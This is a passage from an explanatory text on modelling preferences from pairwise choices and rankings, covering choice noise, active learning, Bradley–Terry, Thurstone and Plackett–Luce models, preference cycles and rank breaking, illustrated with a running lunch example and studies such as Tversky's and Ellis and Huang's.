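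Some pairs should come up more than once, because a single answer can't reveal choice noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, mixed in with many others. The positions of the patients and the order of their features varied to make the repeats hard to spot.

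People gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. (The lunch agent gives its usual answer 67 per cent of the time when choosing between A and B, and 80 per cent between A and C.) Accidental selections explain little of the variation in people's answers, since people could go back before confirming a choice and did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Answers varied more on pairs that people found difficult.

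The repeats also help distinguish noise in each person's answers from disagreement between people. On one controversial pair, 63 per cent of all answers favoured the first patient, but individuals gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, so most of the split came from disagreement.

Noise is a problem in ordinary surveys too. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent studies in which people chose between invented options that differed in several features at once. They found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random. In a talk on the work, King (2024), one of the team, recommends adding a single repeated question to the survey, using it to estimate the noise, and correcting the results. Repeating a question has risks, because people may remember their earlier answer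 or change their minds. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* notes that any survey that gives one person many choices already assumes that preferences are stable and that earlier questions don't affect later answers.

### Picking the next question

After collecting some answers, the forecaster can use active learning, which means choosing the next question by how much it expects to learn from the answer. Bıyık uses this to make up for how little each comparison reveals. The robot asks for the comparison with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences.

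Suppose the canteen adds lunch D, and the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the agent likes D as much as A or as little as C. If the agent compares D with B, the lunch data imply a 2/3 chance that it chooses D in the first case and a 1/3 chance in the second. The average is one half, so the answer carries one bit. But 0.92 bits of that is choice noise, which would remain even if the forecaster knew how much the agent liked D. The forecaster learns only the other 0.08 bits, and would learn slightly less, about 0.07 bits, from comparing D with A or C. Another question about A and B would also carry 0.92 bits, but all of it would be noise if the forecaster already knew the odds, so the most unpredictable question is not always the most useful.

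A related method is the dueling bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. As Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain, the learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and uses the result to choose the next two. One goal is to find the best option in as few duels as possible. "Best" usually means that the option wins at least half the time against each of the others, as lunch A does. If the preferences form a cycle, there may be no such option. Another goal is to limit the loss from showing poor options along the way, so the learner must balance trying unfamiliar options against using ones that have done well.

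A dueling bandit would soon stop offering lunch C. That is fine for finding the canteen's best lunch, but not for a forecaster who has to predict the choice between B and C when A sells out. Active selection also makes the examples unrepresentative, so the choices held out for testing should be a separate sample of the kind of choice the forecaster wants to predict.

### A starting guess when examples are few

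Before the first answer, a model has only its initial assumptions. If other people have made similar choices, their average preferences are a good starting point. A new product may have no such data, so Arcanjo and colleagues tried asking a language model instead.

The method starts by prompting the model with a description of the choice and the person, along with questions about trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 Swiss francs, each minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 20 minutes faster and 8 francs more expensive is worth 2 francs more to this traveller. The method turns such answers into a starting preference model and adjusts it after each real choice.

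Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven data sets, covering choices such as how to travel and which car, beer or credit card to pick. Before it had any data on a person's choices, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a model that started with no information. The largest gain was on the London trips, where accuracy rose from 22 to 62 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent there, better than the model with no information, so the 40-point gain slightly overstates the improvement.

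The advantage often faded quickly. On three of the data sets, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. Data from other people were usually better. A model fitted to a survey of about 6 to 40 people, depending on the data set, gave probabilities as good as the language model's. Most of the benefit came from the language model's general information about the choice, and leaving out the description of the person usually made little difference. The plausible ranges that the language model gave around its estimates were also far too narrow, and the team had to widen them about sixteenfold before the method learned well from new choices.

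### Choices or written instructions

People could describe what they want instead of answering many questions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches in an experiment on choices between lotteries. They give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

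Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, and six tested for well-known departures from standard theory. Participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt to tell an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI's predictions. Their bonus could depend on the AI's choices as well as their own, so they had a reason to take both the choices and the prompt seriously.

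Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts revealed nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted in text. For each of the remaining 267, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 earlier choices and another received the prompt. Both copies then predicted the person's 13 new choices.

| Information given to Claude | New choices predicted correctly |
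|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It looks larger given that Claude scored 65 per cent without knowing anything about the person, so the prompt added only six points while the choices added nine. Claude used the choices about as well as a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, which scored 75 per cent.

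Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested standard theory. Two choices from the easy pairs were not enough, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way. The prompts seem to have done worse mainly because of how people wrote them. Claude's prompts, written from the same choices under the same instructions, did almost as well as the choices themselves, but they were also more than six times as long as people's prompts.

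People were harder to predict when their preferences violated standard theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure sum to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger sum to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not reverse. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general type per person. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 for choices. Among people with no reversals, the two methods did about equally well. One explanation is that people with more complicated preferences find them harder to put into words.

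The experiment favoured choices over written instructions in one respect, since the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A written instruction can cover situations that have never come up, but this design barely tested that advantage. Participants never faced exactly the same pair twice, so it is unclear how many wrong predictions were due to choice noise. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

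Choices gave better predictions for 46 per cent of people and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two they wanted the AI to use. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not clearly different from chance. This probably understates people's judgement, because the two copies of Claude disagreed on only about a quarter of the new choices. That is about three answers per person, so luck could easily decide which method did better. The group averages are more reliable, but they also show misjudgement. People who picked their prompt expected it to do better than their choices, and on average it did worse. People who picked their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated the difference.

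## Fitting a model to pairwise comparisons

A ranking of the three lunches predicts which of two the agent will usually take, but not how often. To predict that, a model needs a utility for each lunch and a rule for how noise affects the choice. The best-known model of this kind, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a positive score, and the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their scores. If lunches A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the agent takes A over B with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

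### From utility and noise to a probability

This formula follows from Thurstone's account of fluctuating appeal if we call an option's usual appeal its "utility" and the fluctuation "noise". We get the Bradley–Terry model if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood of the year.

With Gumbel noise, the chance that A's momentary appeal falls below a level *x* is exp(−*a*e⁻ˣ), where the score *a* is e raised to the power of A's utility. The chance for B is the same with *b* in place of *a*. The agent takes A when B's appeal is below A's. To find the probability of this, we multiply the density of A's appeal at *x*, *a*e⁻ˣexp(−*a*e⁻ˣ), by the chance that B's appeal is below *x*, exp(−*b*e⁻ˣ), and integrate over *x*. The product is *a*e⁻ˣexp(−(*a* + *b*)e⁻ˣ), which is *a*/(*a* + *b*)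 times the density for an option whose score is *a* + *b*. Any density integrates to 1, so the agent takes A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution, which Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. Suppose a person's impression of an option comes from many small stimuli. If the person responds to the average of the stimuli, the noise is close to a normal distribution, as Thurstone assumed. If the person responds to the strongest stimulus, the noise is close to a Gumbel distribution in most familiar cases. A forecaster can use the model without believing this explanation, since Hamilton and colleagues list about two dozen ways to derive the same formula, many of which don't involve noise in a person's impressions.

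### Why only differences in utility count

Dividing the top and bottom of *a*/(*a* + *b*) by *a* gives 1/(1 + *b*/*a*). The ratio *b*/*a* depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so the choice probability does too. Adding the same amount to every utility multiplies every score by the same factor and changes no prediction. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 therefore give the same predictions as 400, 200 and 100. The forecaster can't tell from choices among the three lunches whether the agent loves all of them or can barely eat them. To learn that, the forecaster would have to include "nothing" as an option.

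The choice among equivalent sets of scores is a convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the scores to 1, so that each score is the odds of beating an average option. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 then become 2, 1 and 0.5.

The choices also aren't enough to distinguish strong preferences from low noise. Doubling both the differences between an agent's utilities and the amount of noise leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. The model therefore fixes the amount of noise and measures utility relative to it. If A's utility is 0.69 higher than B's, this means only that the agent chooses A over B about two times in three.

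### Fitting the lunch data

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the 90 lunch choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities:

*a*⁴⁴ *b*³⁰ *c*¹⁶ / [(*a* + *b*)³⁰ (*b* + *c*)³⁰ (*a* + *c*)³⁰]

The exponents on the top line are each lunch's total wins. A won 44 times, 20 against B and 24 against C. B won 30 times and C won 16. Once the forecaster knows how often the agent compared each pair, only these totals affect the fit, not which lunch each win was against.

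At the best-fitting scores, the number of wins that the model expects for each lunch equals the number it actually had. For A, this means that 30*a*/(*a* + *b*) + 30*a*/(*a* + *c*) = 44. Such equations generally have no direct solution, but one can rearrange this one as:

*a* = 44 / [30/(*a* + *b*) + 30/(*a* + *c*)]

Zermelo's procedure is to guess the scores, put them into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guess. If all three scores start at 1, the bracket is 15 + 15 = 30 for every lunch. The first step gives 44/30, 30/30 and 16/30, or 1.467, 1 and 0.533. The second gives 1.620, 0.946 and 0.463. The scores settle at the ratio 4:2:1. The ratio of A's score to C's is 2.75 after one step, 3.50 after two and 3.76 after three, and the remaining distance to 4 roughly halves with each further step.

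These scores reproduce the lunch data exactly, with probabilities of 4/6 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/5 for A over C. Real data almost never fit this well, because the three pairs have three separate shares and the model has only two independent ratios to match them.

Zermelo's procedure can be slow on large problems. Newman rearranged the equations differently and compared the two methods on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. Zermelo's procedure took about 1,270 rounds on average to reach high accuracy, while the new one took 12. On the lunch data, the new method gives A-to-C ratios of 3.58, 4.06 and 3.99 in its first three rounds.

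The new method works best when it updates one score at a time and uses each new value immediately. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* shows that the method can fail to converge if it updates all the scores at once. In the lunch example, simultaneous updates do converge, but the ratio first swings from 7.56 to 3.14 to 4.44.

### The gain in prediction

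The model's advantage over a ranking is its probabilities. It favors the same option as the ranking in each pair, so it also predicts 64 of the 90 choices correctly. The table compares the probabilities by average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on this measure.

| Model | A over B | B over C | A over C | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
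| Ranking with one error rate for all pairs | 71% | 71% | 71% | 0.601 |
| Bradley–Terry | 67% | 67% | 80% | 0.591 |

The table omits a ranking with no allowance for error because it gives zero probability to 26 choices the agent made, which makes its penalty infinite. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for noise at all, and only a little from modelling the agent as more consistent between A and C than between neighbouring lunches. The second gain would be larger if some pairs were nearly tied and others were very one-sided.

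The basic model is also easy to extend. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a version for sports that multiplies the home team's score by a constant. The same method can represent a preference for whichever option is on the left. In the earlier example, the agent chose A over B 12 times in 15 with A on the left and 8 times in 15 with A on the right, so the odds of choosing A were 4 and 8/7. A score ratio of 2.14 and a left-hand advantage of 1.87 reproduce both, since 2.14 × 1.87 is 4 and 2.14/1.87 is 8/7. Other extensions allow for ties, either by counting a tie as half a win for each option or by giving ties their own probability.

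### Predicting a pair the agent never compared

If we remove all 30 comparisons between A and C, A has 20 wins left, B has 30 and C has 10. B has the most wins, but only because the agent compared it twice as often as the others. The model adjusts for this, and the refitted scores are again in the ratio 4:2:1. It still predicts that the agent will take A over C 80 per cent of the time, which matches the removed comparisons, where the agent took A 24 times out of 30.

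The prediction works because odds multiply along a chain. The odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 2 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 4 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues describe an intuitive argument for this rule by Thomas Jech. Suppose A is compared with B once, and B with C once. A beats B and B beats C with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, in which case A counts as better than C. Both results go the other way with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, in which case C counts as better than A. The other outcomes don't rank A against C. Among the outcomes that do, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of A. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams that have not played each other, a claim Hamilton and colleagues reasonably find "a little bold".

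The indirect prediction is less certain than its match with the data suggests. If the model is right, the usual 95 per cent interval for the chance of A over C is 58 to 92 per cent without the A–C comparisons, 62 to 91 per cent with those 30 comparisons alone, and 67 to 89 per cent with all 90 comparisons. Comparisons with B therefore improve the estimate for A and C even when the agent has compared those two directly.

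A preference inferred through a chain of comparisons can also be wrong. Suppose an agent chooses A over B nine times in ten, and B over C equally often. The model's odds of the agent choosing A over C are then 81 to 1, but the same choices are consistent with an agent who chooses A over C only seven times in ten. Even a few direct comparisons between the options at the ends of a chain are worth collecting as a check.

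### Thurstone's version

If the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, with the same spread for every option, the model is the simplest form of Thurstone's. Its choice probability also depends only on the difference in utility, but it uses the normal curve to convert that difference into a probability. A choice share of 2/3 corresponds to a difference of 0.431 standard deviations. Two such differences add up to 0.861, which gives a probability of 80.6 per cent for A over C.

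The Bradley–Terry prediction is 80 per cent, so lunch choices are impractical for deciding between the models. Even if the forecaster knew the other two probabilities exactly, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require more than 40,000 choices between A and C. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give noticeably different predictions when choices are very one-sided. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over D, each nine times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model gives D a 1 in 730 chance of beating A, while Thurstone's gives it about 1 in 16,500. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve, which has thinner tails than the logistic curve used by Bradley–Terry, so it predicts far fewer large upsets. The difference rarely matters for everyday choices like lunch, but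 it could matter to someone who has to estimate the chance of a rare choice with serious consequences.

Both models assume a particular curve for turning utility differences into probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that the wrong curve can bias the inferred utilities. The paper is about language models, which developers often tune by applying the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Kallus instead estimates the curve from the data and assumes only that it never falls as the utility difference grows. This is possible because utility differences add up: the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. With enough such chains, only one curve fits, up to a change of units. Three lunches are far too few for this, so the forecaster here has to assume a curve.

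### When there is no finite solution

Suppose the canteen adds lunch D and the agent chooses it over A all five times. These five choices become more probable as D's score rises, so maximum likelihood raises the score without limit. The model then predicts that the agent will always choose D over A and every other lunch, a certainty that five choices can't justify.

A different problem arises when the comparisons don't link all the options, as when the agent compares D and E only with each other. Multiplying the scores of D and E by a million then leaves the probability of every recorded choice unchanged. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit the data equally well, and some score A above D while others score D above A.

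In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding both problems. As Hunter explains it, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must connect any option to any other. A unique, finite solution exists if and only if this condition holds. The original lunch data satisfy it because each lunch beat each of the others at least once.

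One remedy is to leave out the options that cause the trouble. For this reason, Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance. But an option that always wins may be the one the forecaster most wants to know about.

The usual alternative is a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any data come in. Newman assumes that an option's chance of beating an average option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as adding two fictitious comparisons for each option, one win and one loss, against an average option with a score of 1. A chain of wins then links every option to every other, so a solution always exists.

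With 90 real choices, the prior barely changes the predictions. It lowers the predicted chance of A over B from 66.7 to 66.2 per cent, and of A over C from 80 to 79.4 per cent. It matters much more for lunch D, which has won all five of its comparisons. If A's score stays at 2, on a scale where an average option scores 1, D gets a score of about 10.2 and an 84 per cent chance of beating A. That is far more sensible than 100 per cent, but it depends on the number of fictitious comparisons. With five fictitious wins and five fictitious losses for D, the prediction would be 56 per cent.

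When no comparisons link two groups of options, predictions between the groups come entirely from the prior. Suppose the agent chooses D over E in 20 of 30 comparisons and never compares either with A, B or C. With one fictitious win and one loss per option, the model predicts that the agent will choose A over D 58 per cent of the time, because the prior treats the groups as equally good on average, which is a guess. It is better to ask the agent to choose between A and D.

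### Cycles

The model can also predict badly even when it has a solution. Suppose the agent compares each pair of lunches 30 times, and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 20 times each. Every lunch wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Predicting the usual winner of each pair would be right two thirds of the time. Even the ranking A over B over C would correctly predict 50 of the 90 choices, since it gets only one pair wrong.

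This happens because the fit depends only on the win totals. If each lunch gains a win against one rival and loses a win against the other, the totals stay the same. Changing to normal noise doesn't help, because the model would still give each lunch a single utility.

A simple check is to multiply the odds around the loop. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A always multiply to 1, because each score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The original lunch data give 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1, but the cyclic data give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

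### Learning the preference relation directly

A forecaster can avoid this problem by not using utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, contrast utility models with a function that takes two options at once and predicts which one the agent will prefer. Learning such a function is a form of classification, the standard machine-learning task of sorting cases into categories. The function can represent a cycle because its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent with each other.

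In *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz train a separate classifier for each pair of options. Each classifier takes a description of the person choosing and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly that person prefers the first option. Without a description, the natural estimate is the recorded share of choices that went to the first option. For the cyclic lunches, all three classifiers would return 0.67, which is the best one can do with that data.

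Separate classifiers for each pair can represent cycles, but they require more data. With 20 options, this approach needs 190 classifiers, while a Bradley–Terry model needs only 19 score ratios. If the agent compares each pair only five times, most of the recorded shares will be very rough. If all the comparisons between A and C are missing, the classifier for that pair has no training data, but the Bradley–Terry model still predicts the choice correctly. A utility model assumes that preferences are transitive, whereas Benavoli and Azzimonti note that learning the relation directly takes a great deal of data even to discover this.

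A preference relation is enough to predict a choice between two options, but it doesn't by itself give a ranking. One common way to rank the options is to score each one by adding up the strengths of the agent's preferences for it over each of the others. These totals are a form of Borda score. For the original lunch data, A's total is 0.667 + 0.8 = 1.467, B's is 1 and C's is 0.533. These are also the scores after the first step of Zermelo's procedure. If the agent compares every pair equally often, Borda scores and Bradley–Terry scores put the options in the same order. For the cyclic data, all three Borda scores are 1, so the options tie.

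Other rules can give different rankings. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz give an example with four options whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. The classifiers are right about every pair except one, where the answer strongly favours option 4 over option 1:

| | Over 1 | Over 2 | Over 3 | Over 4 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Option 2 | 0.1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
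| Option 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Option 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 1.1 |

The Borda scores wrongly put option 2 first. Choosing the ranking that contradicts the classifiers as little as possible instead recovers the true order, because overruling one classifier is enough to remove the cycle. In simulations with five options, this rule did better than Borda scores when the classifiers were accurate, but usually slightly worse when they were noisier. Borda scores are also much easier to compute, since finding the least contradictory ranking becomes very hard as the number of options grows.

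### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

Real cycles would be a good reason to give up utilities, and the most influential evidence for them comes from an experiment that set out to produce them. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students choices between five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
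| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each gamble's prize as a number, but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in that chance. Between neighbouring gambles they would take the larger prize, preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on. But the difference in chance between gambles 1 and 5 was too large to ignore, so they would prefer 5 to 1, completing a cycle.

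Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back for the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

One student took gamble 1 over 2 in 75 per cent of choices, 2 over 3 in 85 per cent, 3 over 4 in 80 per cent and 4 over 5 in 85 per cent, but took 1 over 5 in only 15 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model fails for this kind of agent. The five gambles won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of their 80 comparisons, so the model would give them almost equal scores and would never put the probability of a choice above about 56 per cent. Predicting the usual winner of each pair would be right 72 per cent of the time.

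Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases too strong to be due to chance. One student described using almost exactly the expected rule but, when asked whether it might lead to cycles, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The experiment shows little about how common cycles are, because both the gambles and the students were selected to produce them. The students were selected before the main sessions, so their selection doesn't explain the cycles there. Small changes to the gambles also affected how many students met the preliminary session's criterion. Of 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large.

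Later researchers questioned whether the students' preferences were cyclic. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a student whose adviser can meet in an alumni centre, a library or a coffee shop. The adviser chooses the centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the centre, each 20 times in 30. The adviser always picks the place nearest to that day's class, and the classes are in different buildings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The ranking therefore changes from day to day but is never cyclic, even though the combined choices look like a cycle. A forecaster who recorded the day of the week could predict every choice.

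Changing rankings can produce only limited cycling. If A ranks above B 90 per cent of the time and B ranks above C 90 per cent of the time, both must hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and A ranks above C whenever they do. In general, the chance of A over B plus the chance of B over C, minus the chance of A over C, can't exceed 1. The adviser's choices are exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The student with the 15 per cent share exceeds it on gambles 1, 3 and 5, where the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, although with 20 choices per pair some of the excess could be luck.

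Regenwetter and colleagues tested this limit on 107 data sets from groups of people. Twelve fell outside it, but only four by a statistically significant amount, about as many as expected by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, only one student's cycles remained significant. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of threshold rule Tversky had in mind.

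None of this rules out cycles. Changing rankings can fit many patterns of choice, including some that a truly cyclic agent would produce, so failing to rule them out is weak evidence for them. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reviewed and reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four later ones with the same design. Across the four later experiments, earlier analyses had found strong evidence of majority cycles for just over 20 per cent of participants. For about a quarter, there was also strong evidence against changing rankings. Ranyard and colleagues found that the best-fitting models were often ones in which people weigh differences between the gambles, which can produce cycles.

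It therefore seems likely that a minority of people choose in cycles between gambles designed to encourage cycles, and there is much less evidence of cycles elsewhere. A forecaster can sensibly start with a Bradley–Terry model and keep it as long as the recorded share for each pair is close to the predicted one. If there is a cycle in the shares, the next step is to look for a circumstance that explains it, such as the day of the week, because including that circumstance in the model may make the cycle disappear. If no such circumstance is found and there are enough choices for each pair, the forecaster can learn the preference relation directly.

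## Fitting a model to rankings and choices from larger menus

The lunch data contain only pairwise choices, but the Plackett–Luce model can use the Bradley–Terry scores to predict choices from a menu of any size. The probability that the agent takes an option is that option's score divided by the sum of the scores on the menu. With scores of 4, 2 and 1 for lunches A, B and C, the agent takes A from the full menu with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7.

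### Rankings as repeated choices

The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The agent picks the best option on the menu, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. To produce the ranking A, B, C, the agent has to pick A from all three lunches, with probability 4/7, and then B over C, with probability 2/3. The probability of the whole ranking is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38 per cent. If 105 rankings matched the model exactly, they would divide like this:

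| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

A ranks above B in 70 of the 105, or two-thirds, which is the Bradley–Terry probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the general result that the two models give the same probability for every pair.

Gumbel noise leads to the same formula. Fang, Han and colleagues explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that an agent who ranks options by their momentary appeal, which includes independent Gumbel noise, produces Plackett–Luce rankings. The more appealing of two options then behaves like a single option whose score is the sum of theirs. Lunches B and C together therefore act like one lunch with a score of 3, which A beats four times in seven.

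If the options in a ranking have scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ from first place to last, the probability of the ranking is:

*s*₁/(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ) × *s*₂/(*s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) × … × *s*ₘ₋₁/(*s*ₘ₋₁ + *s*ₘ)

A single choice from a menu contributes only the first fraction, and a pairwise choice is a choice from a menu of two. The forecaster can multiply the probabilities of pairwise choices, menu choices and rankings together and find the single set of scores that maximizes the product. Zermelo's procedure extends to this case, with an option's new score equal to the number of times the agent picked it, divided by the sum of 1/(total score) over all the menus on which it was still available. Developers of language models have used the same likelihood on people's rankings of several answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the early models Starling 7B and 34B as examples.

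### Whole rankings or pairs

Rankings can provide many comparisons with little work. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) considers a researcher who wants to compare each pair of 12 algorithms eight times. Running the algorithms two at a time takes 1,056 runs. Running all 12 on each of eight problems and ranking the results gives the same number of comparisons with 96 runs.

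Many forecasters break rankings into pairs so that they can use Bradley–Terry software. The ranking A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. These comparisons are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong probability for the ranking. If the probabilities are 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, the product is 36 per cent, but the correct figure is 38 per cent. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, but three independent comparisons with these probabilities would form one 18 per cent of the time.

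The pairs from one ranking also carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. When three options are evenly matched, one ranking is as informative about their utilities as 2.3 separate comparisons, and one choice from all three is as informative as 1.3. A forecaster who counts each ranking as three comparisons will think the estimates are more precise than they are. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids this by using only pairs with no option in common. Those pairs are independent, but a ranking of four options yields two of them instead of six.

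Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that, with enough data, the scores themselves come out right if the forecaster uses every pair from each complete ranking. A still ranks above B two times in three, which is all the information the fit requires. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, measured how much accuracy this approach loses. In one simulation, they generated 39,800 rankings, each of three to six options from a pool of 1,000.

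| Part of each ranking used | Standard error of a utility | Time to compute standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 0.105 | 284 seconds |
| All pairs, treated as independent | 0.112 | 5 seconds |
| First two places | 0.135 | 11 seconds |
| First place only | 0.187 | 4 seconds |

The standard errors for the pairs allow for the dependence between them. Breaking the rankings into pairs lost little accuracy, while keeping only the first choice lost a lot. The difference in time comes from calculating the standard errors, not the scores, so it is less important than it looks. Han and Xu's standard-error formula for whole rankings averages over every order in which the options could have finished. They also analysed Hong Kong horse races, and used pairs there because the largest races, with 14 runners, can finish in 87 billion orders. A forecaster could avoid most of this computation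 by calculating the standard errors from the observed orders alone.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises two other recent comparisons, whose results differ. In one, breaking rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in practice. The other gives a proof that the Plackett–Luce model is less fragile than Bradley–Terry when preferences are nearly certain. In that situation, a small change in one probability can greatly change others.

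### Ways of breaking a ranking that bias the scores

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that using only neighbouring pairs, so that A, B, C becomes A over B and B over C, gives wrong scores unless all the options are equally good. A beats C in 84 of the 105 rankings above, so the true odds are 4 to 1. A and C are neighbours in only 60 of those rankings, and A wins 44 of the 60, which gives odds of 2.75 to 1. In the other 45, B is in between and A wins 40. Leaving these out makes the two lunches look closer in score than they are.

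A different bias arises if the agent names only the worst lunch. C comes last in 64 of the 105 rankings, B in 30 and A in 11. If the forecaster treats each answer as the worst lunch losing to each of the other two, A beats C by 64 to 11, or nearly 6 to 1. Naming only the best lunch doesn't cause this problem, since A comes first 60 times and C 15 times, a ratio of exactly 4 to 1.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain the general rule that a forecaster who compares an option with anything ranked below it must compare it with everything ranked below it, and weight those comparisons equally. Comparing only neighbouring options breaks this rule because it pairs the first option with the second but not the third. An answer that names only the worst of three options also breaks it, because the forecaster doesn't know which of the other two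 ranked first.

The full likelihood can handle such incomplete answers by adding the probabilities of all the rankings that fit them. "C is the worst" fits A, B, C and B, A, C, so its probability is 64/105. The sum can become very long. If an agent reports which option came tenth and which nine were better, those nine have 362,880 possible orders. Breaking the answer into permitted pairs avoids this calculation but loses some accuracy.

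All these results assume that the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also fitted it to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Scores fitted to all pairs did not converge to the same values as scores fitted to whole rankings, which the researchers attributed to the model's poor fit to the data. A forecaster can check the model by fitting scores both ways, since a gap that persists in a large set of examples suggests that the model is wrong.

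### Adding a copy of an option

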